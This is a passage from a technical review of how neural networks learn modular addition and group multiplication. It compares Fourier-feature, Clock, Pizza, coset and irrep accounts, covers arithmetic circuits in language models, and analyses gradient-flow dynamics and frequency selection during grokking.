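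The researchers tested this on transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, plain stacks of neuron layers) with one to four layers. They replaced each first-layer neuron with the best-fitting sum of one wave in x and one in y, and in most cases the network lost no accuracy. MLPs also kept their accuracy when neurons in deeper layers were replaced the same way. In deeper transformers, some later neurons also contain waves in x + y, which a sum of separate waves in x and y cannot reproduce, so the fit has to include those waves too.

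A theorem in the same work estimates how many frequencies such a network needs. It models the score of an answer as a sum of m cosines with random frequencies, so that the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer then leads every other by more than δm if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

where n is now the modulus. For n = 59, a lead of a tenth of the top score and a probability of 90 per cent, five frequencies are enough. For a modulus a hundred times larger, nine are enough. The counts in trained networks also grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

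This doesn't contradict Tian, whose networks use every frequency because they have to reproduce the full table, not just rank the right answer highest. The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer use all the frequencies if they receive each number as a bare symbol, but only a few if they have another layer or a trainable vector for each number. They say they don't know why.

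How far this result unifies the networks depends on the level at which they are described. Any cosine is positive on some stretch of its circle, so nearly any network of ReLU neurons that each have a single frequency satisfies the definition of an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues accept that Clock and Pizza may be quite different circuits that carry out the same algorithm, as two different computer programs can.

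Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the circuits are the same. (The two works come from the same group, so this is not independent confirmation.) Their argument starts from the form of a first-layer neuron, whose input before the ReLU is

$$\cos(\theta_x + \varphi) + \cos(\theta_y + \psi),$$

where θ_x and θ_y are the positions of the two numbers on the circle and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If φ = ψ in every neuron, all the neurons of one frequency depend on only two quantities, cos θ_x + cos θ_y and sin θ_x + sin θ_y. Those are the coordinates of the Pizza's average, up to a factor of two. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons depend on four quantities, the separate coordinates of x and y. In neither case does the layer receive the angle sum that defines the Clock.

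They then examined hundreds of trained networks, with modulus 59, to see which case occurs. In one "Pizza" network and one "Clock" network, both published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation among the neurons of one frequency. Across all the networks, the two types also had very similar distributions of shifts, differing by 0.02 on a scale where 0 means identical. The distribution for MLPs that add the two number vectors differed from both by about 0.1.

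MLPs that receive the two vectors side by side were the exception. They had four dimensions of about equal weight, and their activity hardly depended on x − y. Tian's networks are closer to these MLPs, since they have separate weight lists for x and y.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) seems to point the other way. It compares networks trained for addition modulo 31 with different learning rules, and all of them get between 0.976 and 0.990 on Zhong and colleagues' test, well within the Clock's range. Adding the Pizza's waves to a fit of the networks' output scores improves the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for an artificial Pizza. But the test uses only the output scores, and a network with four-dimensional neurons can also produce scores that barely depend on x − y without adding angles in its first layer. A high value therefore rules out the Pizza's output scores but does not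 establish that the network works internally like the Clock.

In the same work, Clock waves explain 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial Pizza's scores, and Pizza waves explain the same share of the variation in an artificial Clock's. A good fit to one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, unless someone has also tested the other.

Periodic features also appear in networks trained on related tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds them in an image generator that does modular addition on pictures and reports that they combine through the same trigonometric identities.

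Relabeling the numbers can reveal a sparse pattern of frequencies in transformers that multiply modulo d. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) recounts that an earlier analysis found them using all frequencies, with no sparse pattern, so multiplication looked like a counterexample for a while. Modulo 5, the powers 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³ are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so each nonzero number can be labeled by its exponent. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 + 2 = 5, and subtract 4, because the powers repeat every four steps. This leaves the exponent 1, so the answer is 2. For any prime d, nonzero numbers can be multiplied by adding exponents in this way. A single wave over the exponents looks like a mixture of all frequencies when the numbers are listed in their usual order.

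### When the order of the inputs matters

Combining two shuffles of five objects is a harder test than addition, because the result usually depends on their order, while x + y always equals y + x. The 120 possible shuffles form a group called S5. The network receives a pair of shuffles (a, b) and has to output ab, the single shuffle equivalent to doing b and then a.

In such groups, a representation ρ replaces the single frequency. It assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that combining shuffles corresponds to multiplying their matrices. Representations that do not split into smaller ones are called irreducible, or irreps. S5 has seven irreps, with matrices from 1 by 1 to 6 by 6. One of the smallest, the sign irrep, records only whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps.

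Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks generalise the Clock to such groups. On this account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where tr stands for the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the formula becomes twice the Clock's cosine. As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues pointed out, among other things, that the network's scores correlate with these traces and that accuracy depends on the weights that belong to the chosen irreps.

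Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks for S5 and 100 for S6, the group of permutations of six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying +1 and −1. They propose that the networks use cosets instead.

A typical neuron detects whether shuffle b followed by shuffle a moves object 1 to place 5. This happens when b puts object 1 in the place whose contents a moves to place 5. The neuron's weight for b is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on where b puts object 1. Its weight for a is the negative of the value for the place whose contents a moves to place 5. The two weights therefore sum to zero exactly when object 1 ends up in place 5. The 24 shuffles b that put object 1 in a given place form a coset, and they all have the same weight.

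ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so one neuron detects only half of the mismatches, and another with reversed signs detects the rest. Together, the 25 combinations of object and place are more than enough to identify the shuffle.

Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's weights vary within cosets, searching all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6 for the best match. For most neurons, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation. When they removed the neurons that fitted no coset pattern, 126 of the 128 networks for S5 lost no accuracy, and the other two fell to 99 and 98 per cent.

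When they reversed the signs of the working networks' weights for a alone, or for b alone, accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if only cancellation matters. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should help a circuit that only has to tell zero from nonzero because it keeps the negative sums. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

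Two teams had studied the same small network on the same task and disagreed about what it does. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained another 100 networks on S5 and found that both teams had described the weights correctly but incompletely (*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*). Each neuron uses a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and its weights are also constant on cosets.

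The standard irrep of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced points on a sphere that the shuffles only permute. A neuron's weight for a shuffle comes from applying the shuffle's matrix to one of these points and projecting the result onto a fixed direction. Wu and colleagues prove that a single list of weights has this form exactly when it has both of the earlier properties. They also report that there is one neuron, or a group acting as one, for each ordered pair of points, and that all of them share the same fixed direction.

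This also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learn the standard four-dimensional irrep of S5 much more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest set of points that the shuffles permute has five members for the standard irrep, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons. For the other irrep, the smallest set has ten members and the circuit takes 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of an explanation than a good fit. If an explanation is right and complete, it should make it quicker to prove that the network is accurate. They wrote a program that builds an idealised network from the explanation, checks it with a single input, and bounds how far the real network can deviate from it. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying all 14,400 inputs. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing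 for roughly half of the 100. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network.

The networks averaged 100 per cent accuracy when tested on every input. Many of those without a guarantee turned out to deviate from the proposed circuit, either because the fixed direction varies between neurons or because some pairs of points are missing. A network can therefore be right on every input and consist of recognisable parts even when the best explanation of how the parts combine fails for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a missing guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, since the program may have been too conservative. But they also repeated Stander and colleagues' alterations on a network that could not be using the coset method as described, and the results went in the same direction, so those alterations support the coset account less than they seem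 to.

All of this work examines networks after training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) predicted before training, from the multiplication table alone, which directions the network's vectors for the 120 shuffles would end up using. An irrep is useful by itself only if it distinguishes every shuffle from every other, which the sign irrep does not. The smallest irreps that do are the two of dimension four, and each occupies 16 of the 120 dimensions.

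Jeong and colleagues trained 20 networks on 40 per cent of the table. All fitted the training data within 390 steps, but the median network needed 64,050 steps to get 95 per cent of the unseen pairs right. When they confined the vectors to the predicted 16 dimensions, the median fell to 150 steps. Networks confined to a random subspace never fitted the training data. A network restricted to the sign irrep can get at most one pair in 60 right, and the networks they restricted this way stayed at that level.

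Training moved the unrestricted networks' vectors towards the predicted dimensions, though not all the way. At the end of training, 90.5 per cent of the squared size of the median network's vectors lay in those dimensions, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Eight of the 20 networks stopped at between 33 and 58 per cent and still succeeded on the unseen pairs, so a network can get the answers right without concentrating its vectors almost entirely in the predicted dimensions.

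All 20 networks learned the same one of the two irreps, and Jeong and colleagues say they don't know why. Wu and colleagues' count of 25 neurons against 100 may explain this, since the networks learned the irrep that underlies the coset circuits. However, modestly biasing the starting weights towards the other irrep reversed the outcome in all ten runs.

Most of this evidence comes from permutation groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes a 21-element group of a different kind. Its three one-dimensional irreducible representations depend on only one of the two components of each element, so networks have to learn the three-dimensional ones.

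### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic by predicting text, without being given a complete table of answers, and periodic features have been found in them too. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied versions of GPT-2 trained further on addition problems. Low-frequency features in the model's internal vectors carry the approximate size of the answer, and high-frequency features carry remainders, such as whether the answer is even or odd. A model that learned addition from scratch used only the low-frequency features and was less accurate. Giving it the number vectors of a pre-trained model restored its performance.

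Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1, which each have six to eight billion weights. They found that the models' vectors for numbers lie close to a helix, a curve that winds around circles while moving forward along a line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal notation. Replacing a model's original vectors with points on the fitted helix preserved much of its ability to add. They propose that the models use a version of the Clock to combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum.

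Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied individual neurons in models of the same kind and reached a different conclusion. They traced most of the models' accuracy to a sparse set of neurons. Each responds to a simple pattern, such as an input within a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. They found no overall procedure connecting these neurons and called the result a "bag of heuristics".

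The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A neuron that receives a wave of period 10 and outputs only the positive part responds to five neighbouring last digits, and with a higher threshold it responds to three or even one. Someone who examined neurons one by one would record this as a rule about last digits, while someone who fitted curves to whole vectors would see a circle. McCracken and colleagues' approximate cosets are the same phenomenon in a smaller network.

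Researchers still disagree about how language models organise this computation. If the models run a Clock, the neurons for each period should be spread around the circle so that their errors cancel, as they do in Tian's blocks. If the models use a loose collection of heuristics, the neurons need not be spread this way, and several rules could fail on the same input. In modular addition, researchers can test every input and compare the weights with an exact solution. The studies of language models explain most of the accuracy on limited ranges of numbers, which shows that periodic codes matter but not that the models carry out an exact rule.

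## Why the parts of the loss evolve separately at the start of training

Trained networks have blocks that match the algebra, but gradient descent updates individual weights, and each weight appears in many potentials. With d = 23, one input coefficient appears in 484 of the potentials that involve both inputs. Whether all of these potentials reach their targets depends on how strongly they interfere with one another during training.

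### How a potential moves

Let z_h be the list of coefficients of hidden neuron h, and let r_i(z_h) be the product that this neuron contributes to potential i. The potential ρ_i is the average of these products over all q neurons, as in Wang and Wang's version.

The loss L depends on the weights only through the potentials, so the chain rule gives the motion of each neuron under gradient flow. If the unit of time absorbs the factor 1/q, it is

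$$\frac{dz_h}{dt} = -\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho_j}\,\nabla r_j(z_h).$$

The gradient ∇r_j lists how fast the product r_j changes with each coefficient. Every potential on which the loss has a nonzero slope therefore pulls on the neuron, in the direction that changes its own product fastest. Applying the chain rule once more, to ρ_i, gives

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = -\sum_j G_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\rho_j},\qquad G_{ij} = \frac1q\sum_{h}\nabla r_i(z_h)\cdot\nabla r_j(z_h).$$

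With complex coefficients, one of the two gradients is conjugated. The diagonal entry G_ii measures how fast potential i responds to the slope of the loss with respect to potential i. The off-diagonal entry G_ij measures how much the slope with respect to potential j also moves potential i.

For example, take two potentials with G₁₁ = G₂₂ = 3 and G₁₂ = 1, and the loss ½(ρ₁ − 1)² + ½ρ₂². If both start at 0, the unwanted potential ρ₂ is already at its target. But the slope in ρ₁ is −1, so ρ₁ rises at a rate of 3, and the coupling G₁₂ makes ρ₂ rise away from its target at a rate of 1. The loss still falls. Tian proves that it can never rise under this equation, whatever the off-diagonal entries are, because G is built from products of gradients with themselves.

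### What random weights do to G

Suppose the coefficients are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. For the products z₁z₂z₃ and z₁z₂z₄, the gradients are

$$(z_2z_3,\;z_1z_3,\;z_1z_2,\;0)\quad\text{and}\quad(z_2z_4,\;z_1z_4,\;0,\;z_1z_2).$$

The diagonal entry for z₁z₂z₃ is the average of z₂²z₃² + z₁²z₃² + z₁²z₂², which is 3. The cross entry is the average of (z₁² + z₂²)z₃z₄. Since z₃ is negative as often as it is positive, this average is 0.

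The same is true for any two different products of three distinct coefficients. At least one coefficient appears an odd number of times in their cross entry, so its random sign makes the entry average to zero. With infinitely many neurons, G is therefore diagonal.

A real network has finitely many neurons, so the cancellation is incomplete. For a single neuron, (z₁² + z₂²)z₃z₄ has a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.83. Averaging over 1,024 neurons divides this by 32, which leaves a typical cross entry of about 0.09, compared with a diagonal entry of 3. Reducing the cross entry by another factor of ten requires a hundred times as many neurons.

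Tian's Theorem 6 states that, for modular addition, G becomes diagonal and each potential evolves independently of the others if the weights are independent Gaussians and the width goes to infinity. G becomes diagonal only in relative terms, because Tian adds up the neurons instead of averaging. The cross entries grow like √q while the diagonal grows like q, so their ratio goes to zero. Tian says the theorem holds at the moment training starts. It includes only the first two terms of the loss, −2r_kkk and the squares of the potentials that draw on both inputs.

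He and colleagues call Tian's argument a heuristic derivation and point out that it leaves open how finitely many neurons behave. They use "decoupled" to describe neurons that don't influence each other while all weights are small, whereas in Theorem 6 the term describes the potentials.

### The terms that the theorem leaves out

In the shortened loss, every potential has its own squared term, so the slope in one potential doesn't depend on any other. The two terms that the theorem drops contain squared sums such as |r₁ + r₂|², whose slope in r₁ also depends on r₂. Potentials in the same sum would therefore affect each other through the loss even if G were diagonal.

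For some of them, G isn't diagonal either. An example is the pair |a₁|²c and |a₂|²c, where a₁ and a₂ are the coefficients of the first input at frequencies 1 and 2, and c is an output coefficient. Their slopes with respect to c, |a₁|² and |a₂|², are never negative, so the product of the slopes has a positive average at any width. For complex Gaussian coefficients of average squared size 1, the cross entry is 1 and the diagonal entries are 4 (if c belongs to a third frequency). This doesn't arise in Wang and Wang's analysis because they treat all coefficients as independent real numbers. They leave the complex case to future work. In an actual network, the coefficient at k determines the one at −k, which is why the squares appear.

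Both problems can be avoided by following the sums of single-input potentials that appear in the loss, one for each wave in the output, instead of the individual potentials. Tian's theorem doesn't do this. The full loss then splits into separate squares, and G is also diagonal for these sums at infinite width. The initial weights are independent and have the same distribution for every number, so shifting x, y or n by a fixed amount leaves the starting distribution unchanged. Different waves respond differently to such shifts, so any nonzero average coupling between them would change under a shift. Since the distribution doesn't change, the average coupling must be zero. At the first moment of training, the separation therefore extends to the full loss, as long as the parts are waves in the output rather than individual products.

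### What separation buys

When the potentials separate, a problem with thousands of interacting weights turns into a list of one-variable equations. With G_ii held constant and time rescaled, a wanted potential obeys dr/dt = 1 − r. Starting from 0, the solution is

$$r(t) = 1 - e^{-t},$$

which approaches the target 1 without ever passing it. An unwanted potential decays to 0 in the same way.

Tian compares this with a network of 1,024 neurons trained on addition modulo 23. The sum of the 22 wanted potentials approached 22, as it should, while the unwanted ones that draw on both inputs went to 0. Tian says the formula matches the rough shape of the curve, which seems fair. It can't match the very beginning if the weights start small, because G_ii grows with the fourth power of their size. Weights a tenth as large reduce G_ii from 3 to 0.0003, so the potential barely moves until the weights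 have grown.

The measured curve also ripples before it settles, which the formula doesn't predict. Tian tries to explain the ripples by letting the diagonal entry of G change along with the error, which gives an equation with oscillating solutions. This explanation is doubtful because the equation makes the diagonal entry oscillate around zero, but the entry is a sum of squares and can't be negative. As long as it is positive, an isolated potential moves towards its target without turning back. The ripples more likely come from something the separated description leaves out, such as coupling between the potentials or the momentum in Adam.

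Separation at finite width is also much better for wanted potentials than for unwanted ones. Take z₁z₂z₃ as wanted and z₁z₂z₄ as unwanted, with 1,024 neurons and the same loss as in the first example. The unwanted potential typically starts about 1/32, or 0.03, away from 0, so its own slope pulls it back at a rate of about 3 × 0.03 = 0.09. The wanted potential has a slope of −1 and pushes the unwanted one at the same rate, through a cross entry of typical size 0.09. Adding neurons shrinks both rates by the same factor, so it reduces the disturbance but does not make the unwanted potential more independent. Smaller starting weights make it less independent, because halving them divides the push by 16 and the potential's own pull by 128.

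### After the first moment

Theorem 6 needs Gaussian weights, and gradient flow starts to change their distribution immediately. For example, two neurons with coefficients (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) have products z₁z₂z₃ of 1 and −1, which cancel in the average. The gradient of the product is (1, 1, 1) for both, so training moves both the same way. Shortly afterwards they might be at (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) and (−0.9, −0.9, −0.9), with products of 1.33 and −0.73, and the potential has risen to 0.3. The potential could rise only because training broke the balance between positive and negative weights, the same balance that made the cross entries cancel.

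However, the damage to G is delayed. Each entry of G is an average of products of four weights. To find its rate of change, we replace a weight in each product with that weight's velocity, which is made of products of two weights, so we get products of five weights. A Gaussian makes z and −z equally likely, so products of an odd number of weights average to zero, and the rate of change of G is zero at the start. Wang and Wang use the same parity argument, which works whenever every potential is a product of an odd number of weights. By adding a symmetry assumption, they reach the much stronger claim that the separation lasts for the whole run.

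Neither paper calculates what happens next without that assumption, but the calculation takes only one more derivative. That derivative contains products of six weights, whose average need not be zero, so coupling can appear as a term proportional to t².

For z₁z₂z₃ and z₁z₂z₄, suppose this time that both have the target 1, with the loss ½(ρ₁ − 1)² + ½(ρ₂ − 1)² and an infinitely wide network. Working out the Gaussian averages gives

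$$\rho_1 \approx \rho_2 \approx 3t,\qquad G_{12} \approx 30\,t^2.$$

When both potentials are a tenth of the way to their targets, the cross entry is about 0.03, or one per cent of the diagonal. But it grows faster than the potentials do, and the approximation doesn't cover the later part of the run.

Coupling is weaker in modular addition than in this example. Wanted potentials of different frequencies share no coefficients. At infinite width, the unwanted potentials start at exactly 0, where their slope is also 0, so only the wanted potentials move the weights. The t² term also cancels at infinite width, because the wanted potentials leave the angles of different waves random relative to one another. In a finite network, the unwanted potentials start slightly away from 0, which causes coupling.

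Theorem 6 applies only at the start of training, so it does not prove that every potential reaches its target. A proof would also have to show that the coupling stays weak throughout training and that the diagonal entries of G stay away from zero. If all the weights are zero, for example, every entry of G is 0 and there is no coupling. Every wanted potential then has a slope pointing towards its target, but none of them moves. Tian suggests that the theorem explains why very wide networks train better. It does give a reason why their first steps interfere less with one another, but the later steps need a separate argument.

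### Training in which the hidden weights barely move

G stays almost constant in a well-studied kind of training called the kernel regime. Whether training is in this regime depends on how the network's output scales with its width. If the output is an average over q neurons, as in Wang and Wang's version, the weights have to move by a fixed amount to change it noticeably, however large q is. If the sum is divided by √q instead, changing every weight by about 1/√q is enough, because the q small changes add up. Each weight therefore moves less as q grows. The regime is named after the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. G is the same object, written for potentials instead of examples.

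The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) reports that the kernel's order of magnitude stays fixed as the width n increases, while its rate of change shrinks like 1/n. *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) derives a chain of equations that describes how the kernel changes in deep networks of finite width. In this chain, the change of each kernel depends on another kernel with one more input.

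In the kernel regime, the separation at the start lasts. If G is diagonal and hardly changes, every wave in the output approaches its target exponentially, and a network trained on the full addition table ends with zero loss and is right on every input. But the hidden weights stay close to their random starting values, so each neuron still contains a mixture of all frequencies, and the network doesn't split into single-frequency parts. Separation of the potentials therefore can't produce the blocks found in trained networks. Those blocks form only if the hidden weights move far from their starting values, which also changes G.

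A network's regime depends on its width, the size of the task and the starting weights. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, work this out for a model in which each neuron multiplies three weights. Its target is a p × p × p array with a 1 wherever all three indices agree and a 0 everywhere else. They note that this is closely related to modular addition. The target is also directly connected to Theorem 6, because Tian's shortened loss is the squared distance between the array of potentials r_{k₁k₂k} and this same target, apart from a constant and the use of complex numbers.

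Yarotsky and colleagues expand the average loss in powers of time and identify which terms dominate as the model grows. With H neurons and starting weights of typical size σ, the boundary between the regimes is where H grows like p² and σ³ shrinks like 1/H. A rough estimate of the starting errors explains this boundary. With unit-sized coefficients and an average over q neurons, each unwanted potential starts with a squared size of about 1/q. For d = 23 and q = 1,024, the 10,626 unwanted potentials that depend on both inputs have a total squared error of about 10, compared with 22 for the wanted ones, which are still at 0. In general, the ratio of unwanted to wanted error is about d²/q, so the random errors become negligible only when the network has many more than the d² neurons of a lookup table.

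If the starting weights are much larger than this borderline, the target is tiny compared with the network's initial output, and the network spends most of its training learning to output zero. Yarotsky and colleagues call this regime free evolution. They also find a kernel regime for their model and solve it explicitly, but the kernel regime disappears if each neuron's three weight lists are forced to be equal.

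Very small starting weights also separate the parts of the loss, in a different way that doesn't need infinite width. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-layer network with smooth activations and a different loss, cross-entropy, which is standard for classification. It assumes that all weights are at most some small number ε and keeps only the largest terms of the gradient, which depend on simple statistics of the training data. For a fixed first number x, the table pairs each y with the answer x + y, which is a shift by x. All shifts have the same eigenvectors (lists that a shift only multiplies by a number), and these are the Fourier waves. The waves therefore come from the data, whereas Tian puts them in at the beginning. In terms of these waves, each frequency inside a neuron evolves independently of the others.

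The result also bears on incomplete tables, which Theorem 6 does not cover. Wang and colleagues withhold 20 per cent of the pairs and show that the resulting error in the gradient averages to zero over random choices of the missing cells. For any particular choice the error isn't zero, so the missing cells couple the frequencies to some extent. The approximation also gets worse as the weights grow, because it keeps terms of order ε² and drops terms of order ε³, which become relatively larger. The weights have to grow before the network can fit anything.

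## How each neuron settles on one frequency

A neuron with random starting weights contains every frequency, but after training each neuron contains only one. The separation of the potentials can't explain this change, so understanding it requires following individual neurons through training.

The loss formula for the two-layer network shows why this is possible. The only term that can lower the loss, −2r_kkk, consists of products of three weights, while the other terms contain products of six. With weights of about 0.1, a product of three is a thousand times larger than a product of six. So while the weights are small, training lowers the loss almost entirely by raising the wanted potentials. Each of these potentials is a sum over neurons, so at this stage the neurons are decoupled, meaning that each can raise its own contribution independently of the others.

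### The energy that a neuron climbs

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, assumes only that the output weights start small. The input weights can have an ordinary random size. At first they barely change, and the output layer learns to predict the answers from whatever the random neurons compute. Tian calls this stage lazy learning. With enough neurons, the output layer can fit all the training pairs before any neuron has learned anything about addition.

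The hidden neurons learn from an error signal that reaches them through the output weights. This signal starts as noise, because the output weights are random. As the output layer learns, the output weights of each neuron come to reflect how strongly its activation correlates with each answer, and the signal then pushes the neuron to strengthen these correlations. The push on one neuron depends only on that neuron's own activation. Tian proves that under this signal each neuron performs gradient ascent on the energy

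$$E(w) = \tfrac12\,\big\|\tilde Y^{\top}\sigma(Xw)\big\|^2.$$

Here w contains both lists of the neuron's input weights, each row of X encodes one training pair, and σ is the activation function. The matrix Ỹ has a 1 for the right answer to each pair and a 0 for every other answer, with the averages subtracted. For each answer, the vector between the bars measures how far the neuron's activation on pairs with that answer differs from its overall average, so the energy is zero for a neuron that responds equally to all answers.

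For squaring neurons and the full addition table, the energy takes a simple form. The terms a[x]² and b[y]² add up to the same total for every answer, so only the cross term matters, and in terms of waves

$$E = 2d^3\sum_{k\neq0}|a_k|^2\,|b_k|^2 .$$

Let s_k be the share of the neuron's total squared weight at frequency k, counting the mirror image as part of k. For given shares, the energy is highest when each share is divided equally between the two inputs, and it is then proportional to the sum of the squares s_k². This sum is 0.5 for a neuron split evenly between two frequencies, 0.52 for a 60 to 40 split, and 1 for a single frequency. A mixed neuron can always increase its energy by shifting weight towards one of its frequencies, so only single-frequency neurons are local maxima. This argument assumes that the total size of the weights is fixed, since the energy could otherwise grow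 without limit. Tian imposes this condition by hand and justifies it by weight decay.

Tian proves that, for every finite group, with squared activation and the full table, the local maxima of the energy correspond exactly to the irreducible representations. Complex representations come in conjugate pairs, like a frequency and its mirror image. For addition modulo an odd number, all the maxima are equally high.

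The theorem also requires a neuron's second weight list to be the mirror image of its first, up to sign. This is too strict for modular addition, because the formula above doesn't depend on how far either wave is shifted. The error affects a later part of the paper, where Tian finds that real-valued neurons restricted this way cannot reproduce the table and relies on small changes late in training to repair them. If the shifts are free, no repair is needed, because neurons with random shifts already reproduce the table in the limit of infinite width.

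The simple form of the signal is an approximation. Tian derives it for wide networks with random hidden weights, assuming that any two training pairs overlap about equally. In an addition table the overlap varies, because two pairs may share a number or share none. For squaring neurons trained on the full table, the result still holds at infinite width, because the uneven overlap affects only patterns that depend on just one of the two numbers, and the pattern of right answers has no such component. The result is less exact when the network trains on only part of the table. In Tian's experiments, the matrices that should be diagonal stayed diagonal to within 8 per cent throughout training.

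### How many pairs and how much weight decay

A network that sees only part of the table climbs a distorted version of the energy. Tian proves that the maxima for representations of dimension m survive, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number n of randomly chosen training pairs satisfies

$$n \gtrsim m^2\, d\,\log(d/\delta).$$

For a general group, d is the number of elements. In modular addition m is 1, so the required number of pairs grows like d log d, while the table grows like d². The required share of the table therefore shrinks as d grows, by a factor of about 3.6 between d = 23 and d = 127. Across many moduli, with 20 runs each, the boundary between success and failure on unseen pairs followed this curve. The theorem gives the rate of growth but not the constant.

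It also doesn't guarantee that neurons reach the surviving maxima. Tian trained networks on 20 per cent of the table for d = 127. With learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the neurons settled on single frequencies. With 0.005, they learned features that had much higher energy but did not work on unseen pairs. When data are scarce, the highest maxima can be ones that don't generalise, and a low learning rate helps by keeping neurons near lower maxima that do. In the extreme case where all training pairs have the same answer, Tian proves that only memorising maxima remain. A squaring neuron then stores the most frequent pair, while a ReLU neuron spreads its weights over several pairs.

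Another of Tian's experiments used modulus 71, 2,048 hidden neurons and 40 per cent of the table for training. In results averaged over 15 runs, the networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Part of the explanation is that the hidden neurons outnumbered the 2,016 training pairs, so the output layer could fit every pair without the hidden layer learning anything. Once the error is zero, the signal to the hidden neurons is zero too. Weight decay keeps the output layer slightly short of a perfect fit, and the remaining error continues to drive the hidden neurons.

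According to the formula, the strength of this late signal is proportional to the weight decay, so weight decay acts as a learning rate for the hidden layer. Halving the weight decay should roughly double the wait. Separately, weight decay influences which exact solution a network ends up with. The late signal also weakens as the network gets wider, which leads back to the kernel regime.

Tian concludes that weight decay can be sufficient for grokking but is not necessary. The hidden neurons also receive a useful signal early in training, before the output layer has finished fitting the training pairs. A higher learning rate, smaller starting output weights or a loss function that takes longer to fit can each give them enough of this signal. This is consistent with the million-step run by Power and colleagues, in which the network grokked without weight decay. Starting the output weights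 at exactly zero removes the initial noise, which sometimes shortened training in deeper networks from 1,000 epochs to 100.

The main gap in this account is that Tian doesn't derive how long each stage lasts. The theory therefore explains why generalisation comes late but doesn't predict when it will happen.

### Which frequency takes over

The energy has a separate peak for each frequency, and the starting weights determine which peak a neuron climbs. He et al. worked this out for networks in which all weights start small, so that the input and output weights learn together. Their main experiments use 512 ReLU neurons, modulus 23 and the full addition table. The two input numbers share a single list of weights, a, so each neuron computes its activation from a[x] + a[y].

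After training, each neuron's weights were almost perfect cosines of one frequency. The neurons also showed phase alignment: the shift of the output wave was twice the shift of the input wave. To test what the ReLU contributes, He and colleagues replaced it after training with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the square or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 per cent, the level of guessing, with x or x³. This happens because ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions of x cancel across the network. The result supports using squaring neurons in the theory.

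In the theory, each frequency inside a neuron has an input height α, an output height β, and a misalignment D, which is twice the input shift minus the output shift. With a constant factor absorbed into the unit of time, gradient flow gives

$$\dot\alpha = 2\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \dot\beta = \alpha^2\cos D,\qquad \dot D = -\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D.$$

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, but their separate equations for the two shifts give a plus.) These equations include no other frequencies or neurons. A frequency whose waves are misaligned by more than 90 degrees shrinks at first, but the last equation moves D towards zero, and both heights then grow.

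Alignment requires little growth in the heights α and β. The equations keep α²β sin D constant, so by the time both heights have doubled, sin D has fallen to an eighth of its initial value. If D started at 90 degrees, it has fallen to about 7 degrees by then.

Then size takes over. Suppose two frequencies are aligned and each has α = √2 β, a ratio that the equations preserve. Each output height then follows

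$$\beta(t) = \frac{\beta_0}{1-2\beta_0t}.$$

Suppose one frequency starts with an amplitude of 1.1 and the other with an amplitude of 1, in some small unit. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, to 110, the smaller has only reached 10, so a 10 per cent lead has become a ratio of 11 to 1. The growth is faster than exponential because a frequency's growth rate rises with its amplitude.

The same equations show that, for heights in this ratio, a frequency that starts 90 degrees out of alignment takes about 21 per cent longer to take off than an aligned one of the same size. If it starts about 21 per cent larger, the two take off at the same time.

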